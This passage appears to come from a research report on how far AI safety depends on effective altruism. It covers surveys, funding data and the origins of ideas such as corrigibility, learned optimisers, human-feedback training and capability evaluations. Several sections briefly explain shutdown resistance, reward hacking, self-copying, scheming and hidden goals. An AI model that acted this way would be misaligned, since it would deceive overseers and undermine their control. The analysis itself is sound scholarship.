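Respondents were much less sure about EA's ideas. A few argued that EA could bring useful habits to the field, such as rigorous prioritisation, while others said that nobody should have to accept EA's assumptions to work on AI safety. One respondent warned against changing names for bad reasons and wanted EA to take responsibility for its history, including the FTX scandal.

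These answers are good evidence of what EA's central figures hoped for in 2023. They can't show whether people from outside EA then joined the field. Some respondents also felt rushed because the organisers had underestimated how long the survey would take.

### What 19 safety experts said

Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts for the same forum. They wrote to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Redwood Research and GovAI, and 19 replied. Most of them agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand.

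Most also thought that taking part in EA, for example by going to its conferences, improved people's safety work. The 14 who answered this question gave a mean rating of 4.9, presumably on the same seven-point scale. They credited EA with teaching people to reason well, take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. They complained that it could make researchers look like cult members, or draw promising ones into abstract and unproductive work.

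An expert can hold both views without contradiction. Someone might learn at an EA group how to compare research projects and still think that a policy institute with "effective altruism" in its name will struggle to get a meeting with a senator. If many people in the field think this way, the field's public use of the EA name will understate what its members have learned from EA.

The experts' answers on how much of EA's talent and money AI should receive ranged from about 20% to about 100%. Those who worked on governance agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that the field needed more people from outside EA. Each group had only 11 people, and three people were in both, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

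The low response rate matters even more. If ten of the 19 respondents supported dropping the brand, the share among all 54 people surveyed could be anywhere from 19%, if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 83%, if they all agreed. The 54 were also a selected group. Justen and colleagues describe the results as the views of experts well known to experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and add that such staff are less likely to know experts who think EA makes safety work worse.

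The organisers also asked how people outside EA who do important safety work see the movement. Thirteen experts answered, and their mean rating was 4.0, with favourable and unfavourable answers evenly balanced. But the organisers were asking their own contacts what other people thought, which is less informative than asking those people directly.

The organisers also asked the wider EA community similar questions, but they announced the survey in only one forum post and got 36 responses. Michel Justen, who summarised the responses, thought they were probably not representative. In the written comments, seven people wanted EA and AI safety to stay distinct, and five worried that a close association would make the public or policymakers suspicious of AI safety. One instead feared that AI safety would become diluted, and pointed to distrust between animal advocates inside and outside EA.

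The forum's 2024 survey covered funding and hiring instead. Only 25 attendees answered it, according to Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*.

### Deference to Open Philanthropy

The 2023 invitees also received a shorter, anonymous survey, which asked how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), the mean answer among 23 respondents was 4.4. The mean for the Centre for Effective Altruism was 2.1.

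The movement's main funder therefore influenced these organisations' priorities more than the movement's central body did. In the main survey, three people also said EA might be making a mistake by relying too much on Open Philanthropy.

A score slightly above the midpoint has several possible explanations. Some directors may have chosen projects they expected Open Philanthropy to fund. Others may have trusted its research, or given it a high score because they already agreed with it. Only the first group would be likely to change course quickly if a different donor offered them money.

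The question went mostly to people who build the EA movement, so the answers may not apply to AI safety organisations. METR, which has many donors, might give a much lower score than a group funded mostly by Coefficient. The answers also date from the year after FTX collapsed, when there were few other large donors. Asking the directors of safety organisations the same question today would give better evidence of dependence than asking whether they call themselves effective altruists.

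### AE Studio's two samples

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 EA members. It recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had grant funding at the time. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) lists $3,720 in donations for the alignment sample, which implies 93 eligible respondents.

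Participants worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR and many smaller groups. When one reader suspected that the survey had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare, AE replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had some form of funding and about 75% had done this work for more than a year. The respondents were therefore probably real alignment researchers, but people who don't read LessWrong or the EA Forum would rarely have seen the survey.

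About 55% of the alignment researchers described themselves as politically progressive, compared with about 80% of the EA members. The EA members scored higher on compassion as a moral value, and the researchers scored higher on liberty. If these differences hold beyond the people surveyed, alignment researchers differ from EA members in their politics and values as well as their jobs.

But AE didn't design the surveys to measure overlap between the groups. AE intended the EA survey for members who were not doing technical alignment work, so an alignment researcher who was also a committed effective altruist belonged in the alignment sample. When a reader asked about this, AE agreed that some overlap was unavoidable. In its write-up, AE doesn't report how many of the 125 researchers were also EA members.

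### The dispute over what engaged members prioritise

In AE's most disputed result, EA respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected the community to put AI risk first. They predicted that AI risk would average 4.43 on a five-point scale, but it averaged 3.84. About 25% agreed that EA should focus mainly on longtermist causes, while about 45% disagreed.

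Rethink Priorities objected that its own, larger surveys showed a different pattern. AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among more than 500 people working for EA organisations and 800 working directly on a cause. Support for global poverty was stronger among less engaged members. Rethink thought the community was divided over longtermism rather than lukewarm about it.

Part of the disagreement came from the wording. AE asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent can call every cause promising. Rethink asked how much of EA's resources each cause should get, which forces people to prioritize. Rethink also thought that "promising" might suggest a young project with room to grow. AE said it would give Rethink's results more weight when deciding what to do, but stood by its own results. Both accepted that a substantial minority of members thought EA had moved too far towards AI.

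The next full EA Survey mostly supported Rethink. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports about 1,850 responses, with AI risk and global health tied for first place. AI was a top priority for 35% of respondents and global health for 30%. Highly engaged members rated AI higher than less engaged members did, and wanted 39% of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% for the less engaged. But animal welfare was among the top-rated causes for the first time, and highly engaged members favoured it too, so AE's respondents were not as unusual as they first seemed.

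AE excluded alignment researchers from its EA sample, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. For example, if 100 engaged members include 30 alignment researchers who all put AI first and 70 other people, half of whom do, then 65% of the whole group puts AI first. Surveying the researchers separately lowers that figure to 50%.

The donations also suggest that AE's EA sample included unusually many people who care most about animals. Respondents could choose where their $40 went, and about half of the 164 who did so picked an animal charity. Pedersen and Moss's respondents would have given animals only about 24% of EA's resources. The charities on AE's list may have affected what its respondents chose.

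The two surveys differ, but in both, many of EA's most active members don't put AI first, so the number of active members is a poor guide to the number of effective altruists in AI safety.

### Three reasons the EA share might fall

Even a good survey that found a falling share of effective altruists among AI safety workers would not show why the share fell. Newcomers might have joined from outside EA, existing workers might have left EA, or they might still belong to it but no longer say so.

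The field has grown fast enough for newcomers alone to have a large effect. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Non-technical work, such as policy, grew from 100 people to 500, while technical research doubled. To see how different changes can produce the same result, suppose half of the 400 people in 2022 identified as effective altruists. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

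| What happens after 2022 | People in the field | People who say they are effective altruists | Reported share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 newcomers join, of whom 130 identify with EA | 1,100 | 330 | 30% | 30% |
| Nobody joins, and 80 members leave EA but stay in the field | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30% |
| Nobody joins, and 80 members hide the label | 400 | 120 | 30% | 50% |

In the first case, the field has 130 more effective altruists than before, even though their share has fallen. In the second, people have changed their loyalties and perhaps their ideas. In the third, only what people say has changed. None of the cases shows who pays the salaries, so the field could depend just as much on EA-linked donors in all three.

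Among EA members in general, there is some evidence that people have left the movement and that others have hidden their ties to it. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 people who answered between December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after FTX collapsed. Compared with a year earlier, 39% were less engaged with EA and 29% were more engaged. 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them.

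On these figures, avoiding the EA label was about five times as common as leaving the movement. That ratio is probably too high, because Rethink Priorities recruited respondents by emailing people who had taken an earlier EA survey and posting on the EA Forum, and people who had left the movement would rarely have answered. The survey also covered EA members working on every cause, not just AI safety. Someone who avoids the label in conversation may still identify as an effective altruist in an anonymous survey.

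People in AI policy have had stronger reasons to hide the label since the political attacks of 2026, when Burns apparently lost his job at the American testing centre over ties to Anthropic. Hiding it could also offset the bias in the earlier sampling example. If a third of the 90 EA members in that sample denied being effective altruists, the reported share would fall from 56% to about 38%. That is closer to the true figure of 30%, but only because two errors partly cancel out.

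Counting the people who answer EA surveys wouldn't settle the matter either. The number who stated their gender in the EA Survey rose from 1,621 in 2020 to 3,245 in 2022, then fell to 1,916 in 2024. Some of the 41% drop could be due to members leaving EA, less publicity for the survey, or less patience with long questionnaires.

### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would draw a random sample from a list of people who work in AI safety, compiled from staff pages and grant records, instead of recruiting through a forum post. It would also follow up with people who didn't reply. Suppose researchers contacted 300 people, 240 answered, and 72 of those (30%) said they were effective altruists. Depending on how many of the other 60 were effective altruists, the share among all 300 would be between 24% and 44%. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the one for the 2023 experts.

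To separate newcomers from people who had stopped identifying with EA, the survey would ask when each person joined the field and whether they had ever identified with EA. If half of those who joined before 2023 still identified with EA but only a fifth of later recruits did, newcomers would explain the fall in EA identification. Asking the same people again two years later would be better still, because people can misremember whether they used to identify with EA.

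People who hide their EA identity are harder to detect. Researchers could ask separately whether people consider themselves effective altruists and whether they would say so to a colleague or a politician. To count people who won't admit it even anonymously, researchers could use a list experiment, in which half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I am an effective altruist". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.3, about 40% of people accept the extra statement, though no one has revealed their own answer to it. If only 30% say yes to a direct question, roughly 10% of respondents may be hiding that they are effective altruists.

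This method needs a large sample. With 150 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points. Even with 500 in each half, a total of nearly everyone in the field in 2025, it would be about 12 points, which is too large to detect a modest amount of hiding.

The survey should also ask about beliefs separately from identity. An earlier EA Survey distinguished "identifiers", who called themselves effective altruists, from "subscribers", who broadly accepted EA's ideals but didn't use the label. Subscribers were demographically similar to identifiers but had usually been involved for less time, gave less money and were less likely to belong to a group. A safety researcher who rejects the label but compares causes by how much good a dollar can do would count as a subscriber. A researcher who just wants to stop a disaster might be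 neither, even if Coefficient pays for their work.

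## Where the field's main research ideas came from

EA organisations originated few of the ideas that AI safety researchers now work on. The field's central worry dates from 1960, and its most widely used technical methods came from universities and AI companies. Rationalists and Oxford philosophers supplied much of the theory about machines that resist control. EA-linked donors have done more to attract researchers to particular ideas than to originate them.

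### Two warnings from the 1960s

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, told a scientific meeting in Chicago that people might lose control of machines that learn. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) expected similar surprises where more was at stake. A machine that had learned from war games might win on points but destroy the country it served, if the game's rules left out what the country cared about. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making far more bottles than anyone would buy.

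Speed made the danger worse. Wiener argued that if a machine acts before its owner can understand what it is doing, the owner must be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In 2016, Karnofsky described a version of the same problem, in which a program tampers with its own reward. A LessWrong member remarked in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* that Wiener's lecture overlapped strongly with the site's own discussions of AI risk.

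The British statistician I. J. Good added a second idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good worked at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a British government facility. MIRI took up his argument decades later, and AI companies now have practical discussions about AI that improves AI.

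### Theory from MIRI and Oxford

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if switched off. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran his own small company, set out the argument in 2008. Bostrom named it in 2012, when he was running Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was partly funded by private gifts.

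In the same 2012 paper, Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If it is true, a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments online for years.

A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. Three MIRI researchers and one from Oxford gave the problem of designing such a system its standard form in 2015, when MIRI relied on private donations. They showed why simple fixes fail. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a job and none if someone shuts it down first. It has a reason to guard its off switch. If its designers offer 20 points for a shutdown, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If both outcomes earn 10 points, it has no reason to keep the switch working.

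The fourth idea concerns learned optimisers, which are trained models that pursue goals of their own. If developers trained a robot to tidy offices in which every piece of rubbish happened to be red, the robot might learn to remove red things. It would score perfectly in training and then throw out a red laptop. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described the general problem in 2019, with support from MIRI, which was then receiving grants from Open Philanthropy. Hubinger later joined Anthropic, where he has studied whether safety training removes hidden goals.

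### Ideas from machine learning departments

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues, some at New York University and the University of Montreal, described them in 2013. They changed a photograph of a school bus so little that a person could see no difference, but the neural network classified it as an ostrich. The discovery interested people who wanted reliable software, and computer security researchers soon took it up. Zico Kolter's work at Carnegie Mellon belongs to this line of research.

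Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came from Russell's group at Berkeley. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a game between a human and a robot. Both want to satisfy the human's wishes, but only the human knows what they are, so the robot has to learn them during the game. The first method for solving such games became impractical as the number of possible wishes grew. Malik and colleagues made the calculation exponentially easier, which allowed them to solve larger games. In those games, the human acted partly as a teacher.

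The same group used this idea to take a different approach to the off-switch problem. Suppose a robot is about to throw out a box of papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants this, which would gain 10 points, and a 40% chance that the papers matter, which would lose 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot waits and the owner stops it only when the papers matter, the average rises to 6 (0.6 × 10). The robot therefore gains from leaving its off switch working, as long as it is unsure what the owner wants and the owner knows.

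*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the group's original paper, thanks two American defence research programmes, an industry-backed Berkeley centre, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's own centre, CHAI. One author also had a fellowship from the National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy paid for most of CHAI's launch, but the paper first appeared two months before the centre opened, so this funding can't have prompted the idea. The intellectual influences were more mixed, as the paper cites both Russell's work from 2000 on inferring goals from behaviour and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

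### Ideas from mixed company teams

In June 2016 three researchers at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley published a list of practical safety problems for machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five of them:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
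- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it needs to know which objects people want to keep, but can't ask about every one.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and uses the same methods on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept some distance from the people who had first worried about AI. It placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" that had done little work on modern systems, and it said that accidents could be discussed usefully without imagining superintelligence. But it also thanked Karnofsky, Toby Ord and two other people from EA circles for helpful discussions, alongside senior engineers at Google. Paul Christiano, the coauthor at Berkeley, had a grant from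 the Future of Life Institute.

The two traditions contributed different problems. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on distributional shift and safe exploration, and drew on statistics and econometrics to discuss distributional shift. They found much less on side effects and reward hacking, where they cited MIRI and Oxford researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deception. This account is plausible for those two problems but would describe the whole list poorly.

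Later critics found the framing too narrow. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for difficulties that the technical definitions left out.

| Idea | First stated | Authors' employers | Known funding at the time | Who works on it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with the wrong purpose | Wiener, 1960 | MIT | Unknown | Most of the field |
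| Machines that design better machines | Good, 1965 | Oxford, Atlas Computer Laboratory | British government | AI companies, forecasters |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2008 | His own company | Unknown | Philosophers, nonprofits, AI companies |
| Orthogonality | Bostrom, 2012 | Oxford | Private gifts | Mostly philosophers |
| Corrigibility | MIRI and Oxford team, 2015 | MIRI, Oxford | MIRI's donors | Nonprofits, AI companies, some academics |
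| Learned optimisers | Hubinger and others, 2019 | Mostly MIRI and Oxford | MIRI, which had Open Philanthropy grants | AI companies, nonprofits |
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and others, 2013 | Google and universities | Their employers | Universities, AI companies |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Russell's group, 2016 | Berkeley | Mostly American agencies and university centres | Universities |
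| The five concrete problems | Amodei and others, 2016 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | Employers, one Future of Life Institute grant | AI companies, universities |
| Deep learning from human preferences | Christiano and others, 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Their employers | The whole AI industry |

Only one of these ten ideas, learned optimisers, came from an organisation that had large EA-linked grants when its researchers did the work. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it reportedly received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, the year the paper on human preferences came out.

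### How human feedback became standard practice

The last idea in the table has moved furthest from its origins. Programmers often can't write down what they want a machine to do, though they know it when they see it. Several academic groups tried to solve this by letting people judge a machine's behaviour. From 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in Texas had people score a learning program's behaviour, and from 2011, Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had people rank a program's attempts. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University worked out how a program could learn from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour.

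In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledged that they followed Akrour's basic approach and took their method of collecting judgements largely from Wilson. They applied these ideas at a larger scale. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to explain why the work mattered.

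The three parts of their method run at the same time. An agent tries out actions in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network learns to predict the person's choices by scoring each clip, and the agent trains to get high scores. If the clips score *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^*A* ÷ (e^*A* + e^*B*), a formula that statisticians published in 1952. With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%, or 71% once the formula is adjusted for the team's assumption that people answer at random a tenth of the time.

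With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary training on a set of simulated robot tasks. They did less well on Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having written a formula for a backflip. The team also saw a small case of a machine with the wrong purpose. When they replaced the human judges with a program and collected all its feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

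In 2018 Jan Leike and others at DeepMind turned the method into a long-term research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. OpenAI researchers used it to train language models to write better summaries in 2020, and then to follow instructions in 2022. Testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Meta, which has no known ties to EA, collected more than a million human comparisons for a model it released in 2023. That year a Stanford group found a way to do this training without a separate scoring network.

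By then the method was not tied to any one community. An engineer at Meta could use it without caring about AI risk, and many companies valued it because it made chatbots pleasant to use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the side effects that alignment researchers have overlooked. If every EA-linked donor stopped giving, companies would still train models this way, and the safety researchers who developed the method would have little say in how they did it.

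### Dangerous-capability tests and company safety frameworks

EA-linked groups played a much larger part in tests for dangerous capabilities. Machine learning researchers had always tested their models, but mostly to see how useful they were. In 2022, with Open Philanthropy's support, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, began testing whether models could copy themselves to new computers. In 2023 a team led by DeepMind published a general case for such tests. The team included Bengio and researchers from several AI companies, GovAI, the Alignment Research Center and universities.

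The tests made a new kind of company policy possible. In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model shows a certain ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the company must first protect the model from theft and block such requests. Without a test, nobody would know when the promise applied. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, with Karnofsky as an adviser, promoted this idea under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and thanked the team for its help. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May.

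At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, an idea that a few EA-linked people had promoted less than a year earlier. The companies included Amazon, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, none of which has any obvious connection to EA.

The groups that develop tests for AI models have remained closer to EA than the groups that use them. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports spending roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* reports a $2.2 million grant to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Without this money, companies and government institutes would still test models, but fewer people could check the companies' own results.

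### What the citation studies measured

Several groups have mapped AI safety research by counting papers, authors and citations. None of them counted how many authors had employers or donors linked to effective altruism, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether the field has become independent. Much of what each group found also depended on how it chose its papers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and kept 383. Of the eight groups of papers, the largest dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest, which included MIRI's work on corrigibility, dealt with undesirable behaviour. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. But using "robust" as a search term favoured papers on robustness, and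 the search left out LessWrong and most company research.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Ahmed and colleagues call ideas from EA, longtermism and existential risk "foundational" to the field. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This material is useful for learning how the EA-linked part of the field works, but it is a poor basis for estimating that part's size.

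Much of the disagreement over EA's contribution to the field's ideas comes from how people define the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which they find appealing but at odds with how many people in the field talk. EA's contribution is small under this definition, but much larger if the field mainly covers the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

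Roytburg and Miller studied who collaborates with whom, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers were on AI safety or on AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased decisions. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. This is consistent with a closed safety community, though ethics researchers kept to their own field almost as much as safety researchers did.

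Some of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics is also weaker than it looks. Half of the repeat authors had published something that touched both subjects. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The reliance on a few authors therefore seems to be mostly not a result of the division between the fields.

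In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 papers from the two fields. It classified 95% as not engaging with the tensions between them. This figure overstates how many authors are avoiding an argument, since a paper on detecting blurred images, for example, may have no reason to mention ethics.

*What holds AI safety together?* covers papers closer to what people in the field read. It presents a network of 1,815 authors from 200 papers. Social science doctoral students picked the papers by hand, partly from LessWrong's and CHAI's reading lists. Universities held the most central positions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but worked more with their own staff. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of the best-connected quarter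 of authors.

Commenters doubted that the universities were so central. Fellows at programmes such as MATS might list the university where they study as their affiliation on a paper, even if an EA-linked donor paid for the research and a company employee supervised it. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as there were in the whole sample.

Companies have a bigger role when influence is measured by citations. Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The comparison left out nonprofits, but the result makes it unlikely that EA-funded groups now produce most of the field's influential papers.

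Someone could measure the share of AI safety papers that had EA support by reading their acknowledgements. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) did this for large technology companies and found that they had funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The same method could count safety papers that thank Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund or MATS. It would miss papers that don't acknowledge their support, as well as forum posts, where many safety researchers publish first.

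### Do funders choose the topics?

Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants are the best evidence that a donor affects the choice of research topics. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counts $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year in Open Philanthropy's public database, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for other technical AI safety work fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

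These numbers are rough because the analysis took a few hours, the author classified most grants by name alone, and the year wasn't over. Coefficient later put its 2024 technical grants at $46 million. If that includes its $25 million for agent tests, those tests received about 54%, and other technical work received at most $21 million, about two-thirds less than in 2022. The shift is smaller on these figures but still large.

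Most of the evaluation grants came from the funder's public call for proposals on testing AI agents. One grant of about $829,000 went to a team at the University of Jena in Germany for a test of whether AI agents can work out the structure of chemical compounds. It brought in a chemist whom EA networks would probably not have reached. Calls like this bring more people into the field while limiting the topics they work on.

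The analysis criticized the result. Its author feared that good tests would show when frightening systems had arrived but would not stop anyone from building them or make anyone act.

Open Philanthropy's next large call, in February 2025, was much broader. It offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, including backdoors in models, ways to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Some of these areas came from academic computer security and others from the theory of learned optimisers. A longer list gives researchers more freedom, but those who need funding will still shape their proposals to fit it.

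Some criticism of grantmakers concerns mechanistic interpretability, the piece-by-piece study of neural networks. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder), Dan Hendrycks calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes the surge to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The 2024 grants don't fit this explanation well, because interpretability was one of several topics that shared the remaining 32%. Anthropic's example and demand from students seem at least as important as grants. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the area, joked that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

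Companies probably steer more research than donors do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Among the institutions Strauss and colleagues studied, only the universities still worked on bias. But just 6% of the universities' papers dealt with risks such as misinformation or medical use, compared with 4% of the companies'. Commercial pressure therefore can't be the whole reason researchers neglect these subjects.

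Even the categories used to describe the field can come from a funder. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviewed 80 company papers and sorted them into categories based partly on an Open Philanthropy document. Such categories can affect which research gaps people notice.

### Does an idea's origin matter?

Where an idea came from doesn't affect whether it is true. Anyone with a laptop can check that altering a photograph can make a neural network misread it, regardless of Google's role in the research. Readers can also look for mistakes in Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis without knowing who funded him.

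Where an idea came from matters more when the evidence for it needs interpretation. Researchers who test whether AI models are "scheming", or secretly working against their developers, often have to interpret strange behaviour. Some scientists quoted by Transformer compare this work to the ape language research of the 1970s, when hopeful researchers read too much into their animals' signs. They note that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI wrote most of the scheming papers. The findings may still be right, but agreement within this group is weaker support than agreement from people who expected a different result. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and document their tests so that outsiders can challenge them.

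An idea's origin also doesn't show whether work on it still depends on EA. Research on human feedback and adversarial examples doesn't need donors. If EA funding ended, tests for dangerous capabilities would continue but would be less independent. Abstract theory, such as the study of corrigibility in ideal agents, is probably most at risk because it doesn't improve any product and few science agencies pay for it.

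A harder test is whether people without EA's habits of thought would have chosen the same problems. Researchers who publish in peer-reviewed venues seem mostly to have chosen others, since undesirable behaviour is a small part of the work Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. But Wiener chose the same problem half a century before EA existed, and Amodei and colleagues offered a reason why so few people followed him. An agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can game its reward in a dangerous way, and until recently none was. If they were right, many academics would have taken up these problems anyway once AI improved, as Bengio did after ChatGPT, and EA's main contribution was to pay people to start early.
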